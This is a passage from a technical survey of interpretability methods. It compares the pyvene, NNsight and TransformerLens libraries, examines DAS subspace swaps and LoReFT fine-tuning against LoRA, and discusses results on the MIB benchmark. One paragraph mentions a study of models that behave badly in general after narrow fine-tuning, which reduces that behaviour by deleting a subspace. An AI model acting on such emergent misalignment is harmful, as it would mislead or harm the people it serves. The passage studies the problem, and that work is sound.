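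Changes to the library can also affect training. Version 0.1.2 removed orthogonal initialisation for DAS, according to Stanford NLP's *Releases*. PyTorch still makes the columns orthonormal, but the same random seed may give a different starting subspace before and after this change.

An intervention that adds a fixed vector is easier to share because it needs no source input. Wu uploaded a set of vectors that steer Llama-2-7B-chat towards truthful answers, in a file of about 0.14 MB, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the size of the model. In the tutorial, the downloaded version and the original give the same answer to a question about insomnia. A trained subspace can be checked in a similar way by loading it and measuring IIA again on the original test pairs. This would also catch saving errors, such as the one described in an early bug report, now closed, which said that `save` did not store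 trained model parameters.

### Configurations compared with code

In NNsight, by contrast, researchers write the intervention itself as code. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes NNsight as an extension of PyTorch. Within a marked block, researchers can refer to the input or output of any module and change it with ordinary PyTorch commands. NNsight collects these commands into a graph and inserts them into the model's computation once the block ends. In one example, a single line sets three neurons in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B to 10, which makes the model continue "The truth is the" with words such as "lie" instead of "truth".

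To train a DAS subspace this way, a researcher would write the projection and the orthogonal parametrisation directly in PyTorch. This takes more work than choosing an intervention type in pyvene, but makes the method easier to change. For example, they could add a loss term that penalises unusual activations, or swap only when another activation exceeds a threshold.

pyvene also accepts custom code. A researcher can define a new intervention class in a few lines or replace the class with a function. Wu uses such a function to apply a low-rank swap with ten directions to ResNet, an image-recognition network. However, saving and loading work only for the library's supported types. The directions in the ResNet example are in a separate PyTorch layer, which the researcher would have to pass to the optimizer and save independently. A custom class has a similar drawback, because the configuration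 stores only its name, and other researchers need its code as well.

Wu and colleagues argue that pyvene has an advantage over libraries that express interventions as code, because its interventions can be saved. This advantage is now smaller, since NNsight's graph can also be saved and sent to another computer. But a pyvene configuration shows the layer and rank at a glance, whereas an NNsight graph lists the operations that the computer has to perform. Researchers can also use the two libraries together, because pyvene can run on top of NNsight.

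TransformerLens, a third library, provides its own versions of GPT-style language models with built-in access points. Researchers attach functions to these points, which have the same names in every model. However, the library supports only transformer language models and has to convert their weights when it loads them. If the conversion changes the residual stream, a direction trained in TransformerLens may not work on the original model, so researchers should test it there before sharing it for use outside the library.

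### Speed

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that pyvene's support for complex schemes comes at the cost of computational efficiency, but give no measurements. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues later timed four libraries on a machine with H100 GPUs. They swapped activations for a batch of 32 prompts, without training anything. Baukit, the fourth library, is a set of tools for reading and editing activations. All times are in seconds:

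| Library | Swap, GPT2-XL | Swap, Gemma-7B | Swap, Llama-3.1-8B | Loading Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pyvene | 0.074 | 0.222 | 0.348 | 5.7 |
| NNsight | 0.073 | 0.227 | 0.335 | 6.0 |
| baukit | 0.073 | 0.220 | 0.352 | 4.5 |
| TransformerLens | 0.205 | 0.208 | 0.332 | 20.6 |

For the two larger models, the slowest library takes at most 9% longer than the fastest. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that people should choose a library for its features and ease of use. The only exception they mention is the slow loading of TransformerLens, although that library also took almost three times as long as the others to perform the swap in GPT2-XL. An extra 15 seconds of loading hardly matters for a training run of an hour or more.

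These times show that pyvene is not noticeably slower for a simple swap. They don't cover the complex schemes that Wu and colleagues had in mind, or the backward pass. In Wu's tutorial, Llama-2-7B-chat took 2.18 seconds to generate a 64-token answer by itself and 2.70 seconds, or 23% longer, with vectors added in several layers. The tutorial timed each version only once.

An example in Wu and colleagues shows how a flexible scheme can waste computation. It reproduces an experiment that locates where GPT2-XL stores the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. The program adds noise to the words "The Space Needle" and then restores activations from a clean run to find which ones recover the right answer. The main code is only about 20 lines long, but it makes 1,008 calls, one for each combination of three components, 48 layers and seven tokens.

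For two of the components, each call restores up to ten neighbouring layers. The code lists the clean prompt as a separate source for each of these layers, so the wrapper runs the model on the same prompt up to ten times per call. The total is about 7,700 forward passes. Giving the restored layers a common group key would reduce it to 2,016, and saving the clean activations once would then nearly halve that. In a large DAS experiment with several interventions, how the researcher groups the sources may therefore matter much more than the choice of library.

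### Version and supported models

The latest version of pyvene on PyPI is 0.1.8. Wu and colleagues released version 0.1.6 in November 2024 and last updated the package in May 2025. Its PyPI page still describes it as under active development, but the lack of a newer release suggests that development has slowed. Ecosyste.ms listed 20 open issues at the end of April 2025.

The library has built-in component names for GPT-2, LLaMA, Mistral, Gemma, Gemma 2, OLMo and the image-and-text model Llava, among others. Its demonstrations also cover recurrent networks and Pythia-6.9B, the model used in the gender experiment. pyreft, a fine-tuning library from the same group, builds on pyvene.

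Stanford NLP states that pyvene works on any PyTorch model without new model classes. A researcher can give the path of any module, but the built-in component names don't always work equally well across models. According to a 2024 bug report, since closed, interventions on individual attention heads worked only for GPT-2. The wrapper also depends on how `transformers` names its modules and arranges their outputs, and the required version of that library already had to change in pyvene 0.1.6. For a model released after May 2025, a researcher should expect to add the component names and test them before training.

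## LoReFT: low-rank subspace edits used for fine-tuning

The low-rank swap overwrites a few coordinates of an activation with values from another input. If those values are learned too, the same operation can improve a model's performance on a task. *ReFT* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2024) introduced a family of fine-tuning methods based on this idea, called representation fine-tuning (ReFT). The main one is Low-rank Linear Subspace ReFT (LoReFT).

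### A learned value in place of a source

The low-rank swap adds U(Uᵀh_source − Uᵀh_base) to the base activation. LoReFT replaces the source's coordinates with a learned function of the current activation:

h + U(Wh + b − Uᵀh)

U is again a d × k matrix with orthonormal columns, W is an unconstrained k × d matrix, and b is a list of k numbers. The edit replaces the activation's current coordinates in the subspace, Uᵀh, with Wh + b, and leaves the component perpendicular to the subspace unchanged.

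In the four-dimensional example, the base (5, 0, −1, −2) had the coordinates (1, 3) in the swapped subspace. With W = 0 and b = (5, 1), LoReFT produces (6, 3, 0, 1), the same result as the swap, but it sets the subspace coordinates to (5, 1) for every input. If the first row of W is instead (0, 0, 0, −1), the first subspace coordinate becomes 5 + 2 = 7 for this activation and 5 − 4 = 1 for one whose last entry is 4.

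U and W each have dk entries, so one edit has 2dk + k trained numbers. For d = 4,096 and k = 4, this is 16,384 + 16,384 + 4 = 32,772.

The training data are ordinary prompts with correct answers. The loss is the cross-entropy over all answer tokens, and the model's weights stay frozen. Wu and colleagues edit the hidden representations of only the first few and last few prompt tokens. These edits affect the answer through the cached attention keys and values.

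LoReFT also skips the source run, which accounts for about a quarter of the computation in a DAS step at layer 15 of Alpaca. This advantage shrinks if the DAS program has stored its source activations, and it disappears if LoReFT edits every layer, because the gradient must then pass through the whole model. Preparing the data is still much easier, because the researcher needs no pairs of inputs and no algorithm that predicts the answer after a swap.

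### pyreft

Wu and colleagues released pyreft, a library built on pyvene, for training and sharing these edits. The researcher sets the layer, component and rank in a `ReftConfig`, wraps the model with `get_reft_model`, and passes the wrapped model to a trainer that accepts Hugging Face's usual training settings. A pyreft call has `None` where a pyvene call would have the source positions.

In its guide to the library, Stanford NLP trains a single rank-4 edit on Llama-2-7B-chat, applied at layer 15 to the last token of the prompt. The edit has 32,772 trainable parameters, compared with 6.74 billion in the model. Training for 100 epochs on ten example questions with emoji answers took 36 seconds. The model then used emoji to answer a new question about dog breeds, which is modest evidence that it had not just memorised the examples.

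This edit takes up 131 KB in 32-bit format and, unlike a DAS subspace, can be shared without source inputs. Stanford NLP later listed support for quantised models and for training ReFT together with LoRA.

### The comparison with LoRA

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a model's weight matrices and trains, for each chosen one, two thin matrices whose product it adds to the frozen matrix. Wu and colleagues compared LoReFT with it on four kinds of task:

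- **Commonsense reasoning.** They trained on a pool of about 170,000 multiple-choice questions and tested on eight datasets. The model gives its answer without any reasoning.
- **Arithmetic.** The training set contains word problems with worked solutions that a language model had written. The model has to write out its steps on four test sets.
- **Instruction-following.** They trained on Ultrafeedback, a collection of rated responses. GPT-4 then compared the model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.
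- **GLUE.** This benchmark has eight language-understanding tasks. They used RoBERTa, a small model similar to BERT, in versions with 125 and 350 million parameters.

The scores are average accuracies, except for instruction-following, where they are win rates. The last column shows how many times more parameters LoRA trained.

| Task | Model | LoRA | LoReFT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | LLaMA-7B | 74.7 | 80.2 | 27 |
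| Commonsense | LLaMA-13B | 80.5 | 83.3 | 27 |
| Commonsense | Llama-2 7B | 77.6 | 81.8 | 27 |
| Commonsense | Llama-3 8B | 80.8 | 86.6 | 27 |
| Arithmetic | LLaMA-7B | 46.9 | 42.6 | 27 |
| Arithmetic | LLaMA-13B | 51.1 | 49.6 | 27 |
| Instructions | Llama-2 7B | 81.5 | 85.6 | 32 |
| GLUE | RoBERTa-base | 84.7 | 84.2 | 16 |
| GLUE | RoBERTa-large | 88.1 | 88.2 | 16 |

Wu and colleagues report that LoReFT trains 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA. The upper figure comes from an instruction-tuning run that used half the rank and still won 84.1% of comparisons against text-davinci-003. Another run used only 1,000 training examples, took 18 minutes on one A100, and won 81.9%.

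The commonsense result is strong, but Wu and colleagues took LoRA's scores from earlier papers, so different people tuned the two methods. They also trained LoReFT for six epochs, while the earlier work used three. With three epochs, LoReFT's average on LLaMA-7B fell only to 79.5. About a third of its lead over LoRA on that model comes from one dataset, HellaSwag, where LoReFT scored 93.1 and LoRA 78.1. DoRA, an improved version of LoRA, came closer to LoReFT on Llama-3 8B, with an average of 85.2.

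Compared with LoRA, LoReFT did worst on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems. With LLaMA-7B, LoReFT solved 26.0% of them and LoRA solved 37.5%. With the 13B model, the figures were 38.1% and 47.5%. Wu and colleagues suggest that an edit to the prompt has less effect as the answer gets longer. LoReFT was slightly ahead of LoRA on AQuA, the multiple-choice algebra set.

LoReFT's small number of parameters saves less memory than the parameter ratios suggest. The figures for the commonsense tasks are consistent with one rank-8 edit in each of LLaMA-7B's 32 layers, or 2.1 million parameters. With gradients and Adam's averages, these take 34 MB at 32-bit precision, while LoRA's 56 million take 0.9 GB. The frozen weights take over 13 GB with either method, and both have to run the model forward and backward. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) also rates LoReFT as similar to other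 parameter-efficient methods in the resources and data it needs for training.

### Is the orthogonality constraint worth its cost?

Wu and colleagues repeated the arithmetic experiment with simpler versions of the edit. Z is an unconstrained d × k matrix, and the scores are averages over three seeds.

| Edit | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| h + Ub | 31.3 | 39.5 |
| h + U(b − Uᵀh) | 37.1 | 47.4 |
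| h + U(Wh + b) | 42.9 | 49.3 |
| h + Z(Wh + b − Zᵀh) | 42.4 | 49.0 |
| h + Z(Wh + b), called DiReFT | 40.6 | 48.0 |
| h + U(Wh + b − Uᵀh), LoReFT | 42.6 | 49.6 |

The variant in the fourth row is LoReFT without the orthogonality constraint. It scored 0.2 points lower on the smaller model and 0.6 on the larger one. The standard deviations across seeds were 0.5 to 0.7, so the experiment shows no clear benefit from the constraint. If anything, the comparison is biased towards LoReFT, because Wu and colleagues reused the settings they had tuned for it.

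A little algebra explains why the last four rows are so close. LoReFT's edit can also be written as

h + U((W − Uᵀ)h + b)

Since W is free, W − Uᵀ can be any k × d matrix, so subtracting Uᵀh doesn't allow any new edits. The constraint doesn't rule any out either. QR decomposition splits Z into UT, where T is a k × k matrix, and Z(Wh + b) then equals U(TWh + Tb). All four versions can therefore express the same edits. The gap between DiReFT and LoReFT must come from training, for example from the starting values or the learning rate, and other settings could reverse it. *PreFT* (Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues, 2026), a study with several of the same authors, found DiReFT the most effective version.

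Keeping eight columns orthonormal takes little computation, but PyTorch by default stores a d × d matrix B for each layer. For 32 layers, these matrices would take 2.1 GB, more than twice the memory LoRA needs for its parameters, gradients and averages. Dropping the orthonormality constraint avoids storing them.

The constraint is harder to drop in DAS than in LoReFT. If a column is too long, LoReFT training can adjust W to compensate. In DAS, the source input fixes the value, so the swap moves the activation too far.

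### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later work confirms the weakness in mathematics. Liang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias-Restrained Prefix Representation Finetuning for Mathematical Reasoning*, fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. On three sets of simpler problems, LoReFT lowered every model's average by 3.6 to 8.1 points compared with no fine-tuning, while LoRA changed the averages by less than one point. On the harder MATH500 set, Llama-3.1 8B's score fell from 59.8 to 42.6 with LoReFT and to 43.7 with LoRA, a drop that may be due more to the training data than to the method.

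Liang and colleagues trace the problem to two causes. When the original model continued solutions that a ReFT model had begun, it solved fewer problems the longer those beginnings were. They also found a direction along which models encode the size of numbers, and showed that pushing activations along it causes errors in addition. ReFT's edits often pushed activations past the point where these errors appeared. But they diagnosed these causes using a different ReFT method, which rescales and shifts activations in every layer. Wu and colleagues edited only the prompt, so errors that build up from editing each generated token can't explain their results.

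Lanpouthakoun and colleagues compared the two choices by training Llama-3.1 8B on GSM8K with reinforcement learning, applying DiReFT either to the prompt alone or to all tokens. Editing all tokens raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.9% at rank 8 and from 64.2% to 68.2% at rank 32, but lowered it slightly at rank 1. This somewhat supports the idea that prompt edits are too weak for long solutions.

An experiment on long texts complicates that explanation. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 8B for texts of a given length. LoRA worked equally well whether they applied it to the prompt or to all tokens, so the effect of changing the prompt doesn't necessarily fade. DiReFT on the prompt alone did fail, but because the model wrote far too much. For most requests of 2,000 words or more, its output reached the limit of 32,000 tokens.

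Editing only the prompt speeds up generation when many users each have their own fine-tuned version. During generation, a GPU spends much of its time fetching data from memory, and every user's adapter adds to this. With 512 adapters on Llama-3.1 70B, prompt-only DiReFT generated 1.9 times as many tokens per second as ordinary LoRA. Its quality was also close to LoRA's on general instruction data. Llama-3.1 8B averaged 49.3 on three benchmarks with prompt-only DiReFT at rank 16, and 49.6 with LoRA at rank 1, which has a roughly similar number of parameters.

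*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the prompt-only design to steering vectors, which are fixed vectors added to an activation to bring a concept into the model's answers. Adding a steering vector is the edit h + Ub with k = 1, the weakest form in the arithmetic ablation. With the paper's training scheme, editing a few prompt tokens worked better than editing every token.

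LoReFT has no clear advantage over LoRA when training data is scarce. In *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025) trained each method on 200 examples per task. On Llama-3.1 8B, ReFT averaged 66.0% on commonsense reasoning and LoRA 66.6%. On Qwen2.5 7B, ReFT scored 72.7%, below both LoRA (78.3%) and the untuned model (78.7%), although it beat LoRA on a broad test of knowledge. Lai and colleagues attribute ReFT's uneven results to the difficulty of choosing which layers to edit.

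Raising ReFT's rank does not reliably improve its accuracy. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), going from rank 1 to rank 8 raised average accuracy from 76.8% to 80.1% in one setting but lowered it from 84.9% to 64.2% in another. Wu and colleagues had earlier advised starting with a low rank, such as 4, and editing all layers before trying fewer.

### What the edited subspace means

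A DAS experiment fails if the model's answers after the swaps differ from those the algorithm predicts. LoReFT has no such predictions to test, because it only trains an edit to make the correct answers more likely. That edit may act along directions the original model never used for the task, so good results don't show that the subspace carries any variable.

A memorisation test by Wu and colleagues shows how much a single direction can trigger. They trained one direction and one number, 4,097 parameters in total, at the last prompt token of LLaMA-7B, and the model recited the first 2,048 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* without an error. This worked in most layers. The model had probably seen the book before, since the same method could make it recite at most 128 random tokens. The result doesn't show that each of these layers has a variable for reciting *Alice*.

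Another experiment by Wu and colleagues comes closer to giving subspaces a meaning. They divided a rank-8 subspace of LLaMA-7B into two halves and trained one to complete English sentences in German and the other to follow instructions. With both halves active, the model answered English questions with lists of advice in German, a combination absent from the training data. They show only two such answers and give no success rate. The labels "German" and "instructions" describe what they trained each half to do, which may not match anything the model stored there before training.

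To test whether the German half carries the language of the answer, a researcher could take the trained U, discard W and b, and use U for ordinary interchange interventions. If it does, swapping that half between an English and a German prompt should change the answer's language but not its content. pyvene can run this test without further training.

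## Learned directions compared with cheaper fixed bases in the MIB benchmark

DAS searches over every possible set of k directions. Another method uses less compute. It fixes a basis (a complete set of directions) beforehand and trains only a mask, which selects the directions to swap. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, compares the two approaches on the same tasks and models, so it can show whether training the directions is worth the extra compute.

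### Tasks, models and score

One part of MIB ranks methods for finding circuits, the sets of model components that produce a behaviour. The other ranks methods for locating causal variables. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe both parts and report on a competition based on them. The causal-variable part includes these tasks:

| Task | Example | Training | Validation | Each test set |
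|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (MCQA) | Pick the colour of a box that the question has just described as brown | 110 | 50 | 50 |
| Addition | "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 |
| City attributes (RAVEL) | "Paris is on the continent of" | 100,000 | 16,000 | 1,000 |
| School science (ARC, easy) | Multiple-choice science questions | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 |
| Indirect objects (IOI) | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

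MIB also includes datasets for subtraction and harder science questions. The models are Llama-3.1 8B (d = 4,096), Gemma-2 2B (d = 2,304), Qwen-2.5 0.5B (d = 896) and GPT-2 Small (d = 768). MIB uses a model for a task only if the model answers at least 75% of the questions correctly.

In MCQA, the variables are the position of the correct option and its letter. Suppose the correct option is the fourth of A, B, C and D in the base input, and the second of P, Q, R and S in the source input. Swapping the position should make the model answer B, while swapping the letter should make it answer Q. In the addition task, the variable is the carry, and in RAVEL it is the continent, country or language of a city.

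A researcher uploads the trained change of coordinates, its inverse and a list of the coordinates to swap, and the leaderboard computes interchange intervention accuracy on a private test set. The score at each layer is the highest among several fixed token positions, according to *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), which reran the benchmark's tasks. MIB then gives the mean over layers and the score at the best layer.

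### What each method trains

MIB's version of DAS saves computation by using pyvene to train only k orthogonal vectors, but k can be large. *PLOT* (2026), which also reruns the multiple-choice task, follows MIB in limiting subspaces in Gemma-2 2B to 1,152 dimensions, half the model's width.

The simplest alternative copies the whole activation vector from the source and trains nothing. The others train a mask as follows:

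1. The model runs on the source and the base up to the chosen layer, and the program expresses both activations in the fixed basis.
2. The program mixes the base's and source's coordinates as in Boundless DAS, except that each coordinate has its own trainable weight between 0 and 1.
3. It converts the result back to neuron activations, and the remaining layers run.
4. The gradient of the loss adjusts the weights, while the basis stays fixed. For the final test, the mask must settle on a definite set of coordinates.

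MIB applies this method, desiderata-based masking, to three bases. Steps 1 and 3 require no conversion for neurons. The program must first analyse a collection of activations to find principal components, which takes roughly as much computation as one matrix exponential.

The third basis comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that converts an activation h into a list of features f, usually many more than d. Its training rewards it for reconstructing h from f while keeping most features at zero, in the hope that each remaining feature stands for one recognisable property of the text. If D is the SAE's decoder matrix, a program can make the swap as

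h_base + D [ m ∘ (f_source − f_base) ]

where m is the mask. This keeps whatever part of the base activation the SAE fails to reconstruct. The same part of the source activation never gets copied, even with every feature selected.

The table below shows the numbers for one location in a model with d = 4,096, assuming eight SAE features per dimension.

| Method | Trained for each variable | Cost of the basis |
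|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 0 | None |
| Mask over neurons | 4,096 | None |
| Mask over principal components | 4,096 | 16.8 million computed entries |
| Mask over SAE features | 32,768 | 268 million trained weights |
| DAS, k = 64 | 262,144 | None |
| DAS, k = 2,048 | 8.4 million | None |

SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1 8B would have 8.6 billion weights, more than the model itself. If the training text has a billion tokens, producing the activations alone takes about 100 times as much computation as one training run in the Alpaca study. Using SAEs is therefore practical only if many experiments share them or someone else has already trained them.

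Neuron masks have far fewer trained parameters than DAS, but they reduce training time by a much smaller factor because the gradient has to pass through the same frozen layers. DAS also has to keep its columns orthonormal, but doing this for 2,048 columns with Householder reflections takes only 2–3% as many operations as running the model on one 80-token prompt. The difference in memory is larger. Including gradients and Adam's averages, interventions at 384 locations would take 52 GB with DAS at k = 2,048 and 25 MB with neuron masks.

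### Where DAS leads

Arad and colleagues give results for RAVEL, addition and MCQA. Each cell shows the mean IIA over layers as a percentage, with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable | Model | Whole vector | Neuron mask | PCA mask | SAE mask | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | Gemma | 48 (62) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 75 (85) |
| Country | Gemma | 49 (57) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 57 (67) |
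| Language | Gemma | 45 (56) | 54 (58) | 50 (56) | 53 (59) | 62 (70) |
| Continent | Llama | 53 (62) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 75 (83) |
| Country | Llama | 47 (53) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 58 (64) |
| Language | Llama | 47 (57) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 63 (70) |
| Carry | Gemma | 29 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 31 (35) |
| Carry | Llama | 35 (45) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 54 (65) |
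| Answer letter | Gemma | 61 (100) | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) | 95 (97) |
| Answer position | Gemma | 44 (77) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 77 (93) |
| Answer letter | Llama | 77 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 94 (100) |
| Answer position | Llama | 46 (68) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 77 (91) |
| Answer letter | Qwen | 35 (99) | 46 (94) | 22 (76) | – | 86 (95) |
| Answer position | Qwen | 49 (99) | 60 (99) | 54 (100) | – | 78 (100) |

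DAS has the highest mean in 13 of the 14 rows. Its median lead over the neuron mask is eight points when scores are averaged over layers and four points at the best layer. On these tasks, the neuron mask has a higher mean than the other two masks in every row, even though its basis, the model's own neurons, takes no compute to obtain.

Some variables can be transferred without training a subspace. At the best layer, copying the whole vector transfers the answer letter in 99% to 100% of cases in all three models, and the answer's position in 99% of cases in Qwen. A researcher who only wants to locate these variables could swap whole vectors at each layer, as *The Geometry of Metaphor* did. Training a subspace at the best layer can still show how few directions are enough to transfer the variable.

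RAVEL is harder for a whole-vector swap because it tests whether a method can isolate one attribute. Changing a city's continent should leave its language unchanged, but copying the whole vector changes both. The whole-vector swap's mean scores of 45% to 53% fit this explanation. DAS does better on all three attributes, though its best score for a city's country is only 67%.

DAS leads except on the carry in Gemma, where it scored lower than the neuron mask. Any set of neurons spans a subspace that DAS could also find if k is large enough, so a perfectly trained DAS should match the neuron mask on the training data. With 34,400 training examples, overfitting seems unlikely to explain the lower score. The optimizer may have failed to find a good subspace, or k may have been unsuitable. On Llama, DAS scored 65% for the carry, the best of any method in the table.

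### Differences between layers

DAS depends less on the choice of layer than the other methods. For the answer letter in Qwen, its mean score across layers is nine points below its score at the best layer, while the same gap for the whole vector is 64 points. This helps researchers who cannot test every layer.

It is also a reason for caution. For the answer letter in Gemma, DAS's mean is 34 points above that of the whole vector. If the mean covers all 26 layers, DAS must do better in at least nine of them, since the gap at one layer cannot exceed 100 points. DAS's lead in the mean may come partly from layers where the whole-vector swap fails only because it disturbs other information, and partly from layers where the trained direction changes the output although the model doesn't use the variable there, as in the two-coordinate example with male and female names.

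### What the extra parameters buy

Llama-3.1 8B has scores for six variables. Averaging them gives a rough measure of how much accuracy each method gains from its trained parameters:

| Method | Trained parameters | Mean over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 0 | 50.8 | 64.2 |
| Neuron mask | 4,096 | 63.0 | 72.3 |
| PCA mask | 4,096 | 53.0 | 69.0 |
| SAE mask | 32,768, as assumed above | 57.5 | 67.5 |
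| DAS | Up to 8.4 million at half width | 70.2 | 78.8 |

A mask with 4,096 trained parameters raises the mean by 12 points when it selects neurons. DAS adds another seven points but trains up to 2,000 times as many parameters. Since DAS takes only slightly longer to train, it is usually the better choice for a single location, with the neuron mask as a baseline.

### Does DAS win because it has more freedom to fit?

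A method with millions of parameters might score well by constructing the variable instead of finding it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) demonstrate an extreme case in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They repeated the equality task of Geiger and colleagues, replacing the rotation with a neural network that could learn complicated non-linear maps of the activation space. The drop in IIA that linear maps showed in later layers for some algorithms disappeared, so the experiment no longer showed where the network stored a variable.

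A non-linear map with eight layers reached nearly perfect IIA on the indirect-object task at every tested point in a language model's training, including on the model's random starting weights. The model began to learn the task only around step 3,000, so the map's high IIA is almost no evidence about the model's algorithm.

DAS is much more restricted, since a rotation can't bend the space. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) makes this point in defence of its own DAS experiments. It also measures the effects of a random subspace and of a swap unrelated to the mechanism, and reports only the margin above them. It then tests two predictions that a mere fit would probably not satisfy: one subspace should affect what the model reports and another its reasoning, and the subspaces should transfer to other types of context.

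MIB's main protection is the private test set. A subspace of Gemma-2 2B has the most free parameters at half the model's width, where it has 1,152 × 1,152, or 1.3 million. With 110 training questions, that is about 12,000 parameters per question, more than Dalton had per pair. If MIB's DAS used the largest subspace it was allowed, its 95% score for the answer letter shows that 110 questions can be enough to find a subspace that works on new ones. Dalton's subspaces, also about half the width of their model, failed on new pairs, so a large subspace doesn't guarantee a high score.

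New questions about coloured objects resemble the training questions. Success on them rules out memorisation, but a direction could also work on new questions by pushing the model towards a particular letter through an unnatural route. MIB's scores therefore need the same kinds of robustness checks as the Alpaca study, such as changing the wording.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* includes a useful baseline in its rerun, a random subspace of equal rank. At low rank, intervening on a random subspace barely changes the activation. When the rank is half the model's width, it copies about half of the squared difference between source and base, so outperforming it is a stronger result.

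*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studies models that behave badly in general after training on a narrow set of bad examples, and deletes a subspace to reduce this behaviour. Deleting a random subspace of the same rank reduced it by only 0.7%, with an interval from −7.0% to 7.6%. The paper acknowledges that this control is limited, because the random subspace contained much less of the activation than the chosen one and only one was drawn. A better control would draw several random subspaces from directions in which the activations vary as much as they do in the trained subspace.

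Noise also matters, particularly in MCQA. MIB's scores come from a single seed. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, three repetitions at one location in Gemma varied by 0.9 points, about as much as one test pair changes the score. This implies a test set of roughly 125 pairs, so an IIA of 77% has a sampling error of almost four points.

### Submissions and reruns in 2025 and 2026

In the competition that Arad and colleagues describe, only one team entered the causal-variable part, and it submitted two extensions of DAS. One passes the features through a small neural network during training. The other, called Orthogonal, uses only a tanh function, which maps each number to between −1 and 1.

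On RAVEL with Llama, Orthogonal raised DAS's means from 75% to 84% for continent, 58% to 70% for country and 63% to 72% for language. The version with the network did almost as well. Results for the carry did not improve (53% against 54%), and those on MCQA improved by at most four points, which could be noise. Arad and colleagues warn that expressive methods may learn the variable themselves, and call for more controls.

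This concern is weaker if the program removes the extra network after training, as their description suggests. The final test would then use an ordinary linear subspace, with no more freedom than DAS has. The improvement on RAVEL would mean that standard DAS had missed better subspaces of the same kind, so its scores in the table would underestimate what a linear swap can do.

*PLOT* reran MCQA on Gemma with the last token's activations. Its mask over principal components averaged 85.7% and its SAE mask 75.6%. PCA also did better than the SAE in MIB's best-layer scores, but not in MIB's means over layers for the answer letter. The paper's own method uses optimal transport, a technique for matching two distributions, to narrow down the location without gradients. DAS then needs to train only at the remaining locations, which takes substantially less computation.

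*From Directions to Regions* (2026) uses another basis, a mixture of factor analyzers, which divides the activation space into regions and gives each region its own directions. A mask over its components beat SAEs on MCQA by up to 15 points, but on Gemma it scored slightly below the neuron mask. The comparison is uneven because the new scores come from the validation set and the others from MIB's published results.

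### One rotation for many variables

DAS requires a new training run for every variable. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2026) instead train one full rotation for a layer without specifying any variable, then divide the rotated coordinates into blocks. Researchers can reuse these blocks for many experiments.

Neighbor distance minimization (NDM) relies on the idea that a variable takes only one value at a time, so many activations should look alike within a block that contains just one variable. Suppose two variables can each be 0 or 1 and occupy one neuron each, giving the activations (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). In either coordinate, every activation has the same value as another one, so the distance to its nearest neighbour is 0. After a 45-degree rotation, each coordinate mixes the two variables, and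 an activation's distances in the two coordinates add up to 0.71 on average.

NDM goes through these steps:

1. It collects activations from ordinary text, rotates them with an orthogonal matrix R and cuts the coordinates into small blocks of equal size.
2. Within each block, it finds every activation's nearest neighbour.
3. It adjusts R to reduce the average distance to these neighbours.
4. From time to time, it measures how much information pairs of blocks share and merges those that share too much. Training ends when no pair exceeds the threshold.

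As in DartQuant, the loss depends only on the activations, so no gradient passes through the language model. For a new variable, the researcher only has to swap each block in turn and see which one changes the output.

Huang and Hahn tested NDM on GPT-2 Small with five pieces of information from known circuits, such as the previous token or the last two digits of a year. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how strongly the effect of the swaps concentrates in a few blocks. The coefficient is 0 if all blocks have the same effect and approaches 1 if a single block has all of it. NDM averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for clusters of SAE features, 0.38 for principal components and 0.21 for a random rotation.

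Most of NDM's lead over the SAE clusters comes from versions of the score that divide each effect by the block's size or variance. On the raw effects, NDM averages 0.69 and the SAE clusters average 0.68. Huang and Hahn also chose NDM's settings using results from these same tests, which makes its scores somewhat too favourable.

The larger models were Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2 2B. The prompts stated something false, for example that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and then asked for the field of his prize. Qwen gave the prompt's answer about 60% of the time and otherwise the one it remembered. Swapping in one block of 256 dimensions from a prompt about an invented person made Qwen give the prompt's answer 100% of the time. When only the false statement in the source prompt named an invented person, swapping in the same block did not change how often Qwen gave the remembered answer.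 A different block of 64 dimensions affected only the route that copies from the prompt.

The smallest blocks had 32 dimensions. Huang and Hahn expect variables with few values to occupy smaller subspaces, so even the smallest block may hold more than the variable a researcher is looking for. To compare NDM directly with DAS, researchers could train a mask over NDM's blocks on MIB's tasks. If the mask came close to DAS on the city attributes, the rotation would be worth the compute after a few variables.

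## Models too large for one GPU

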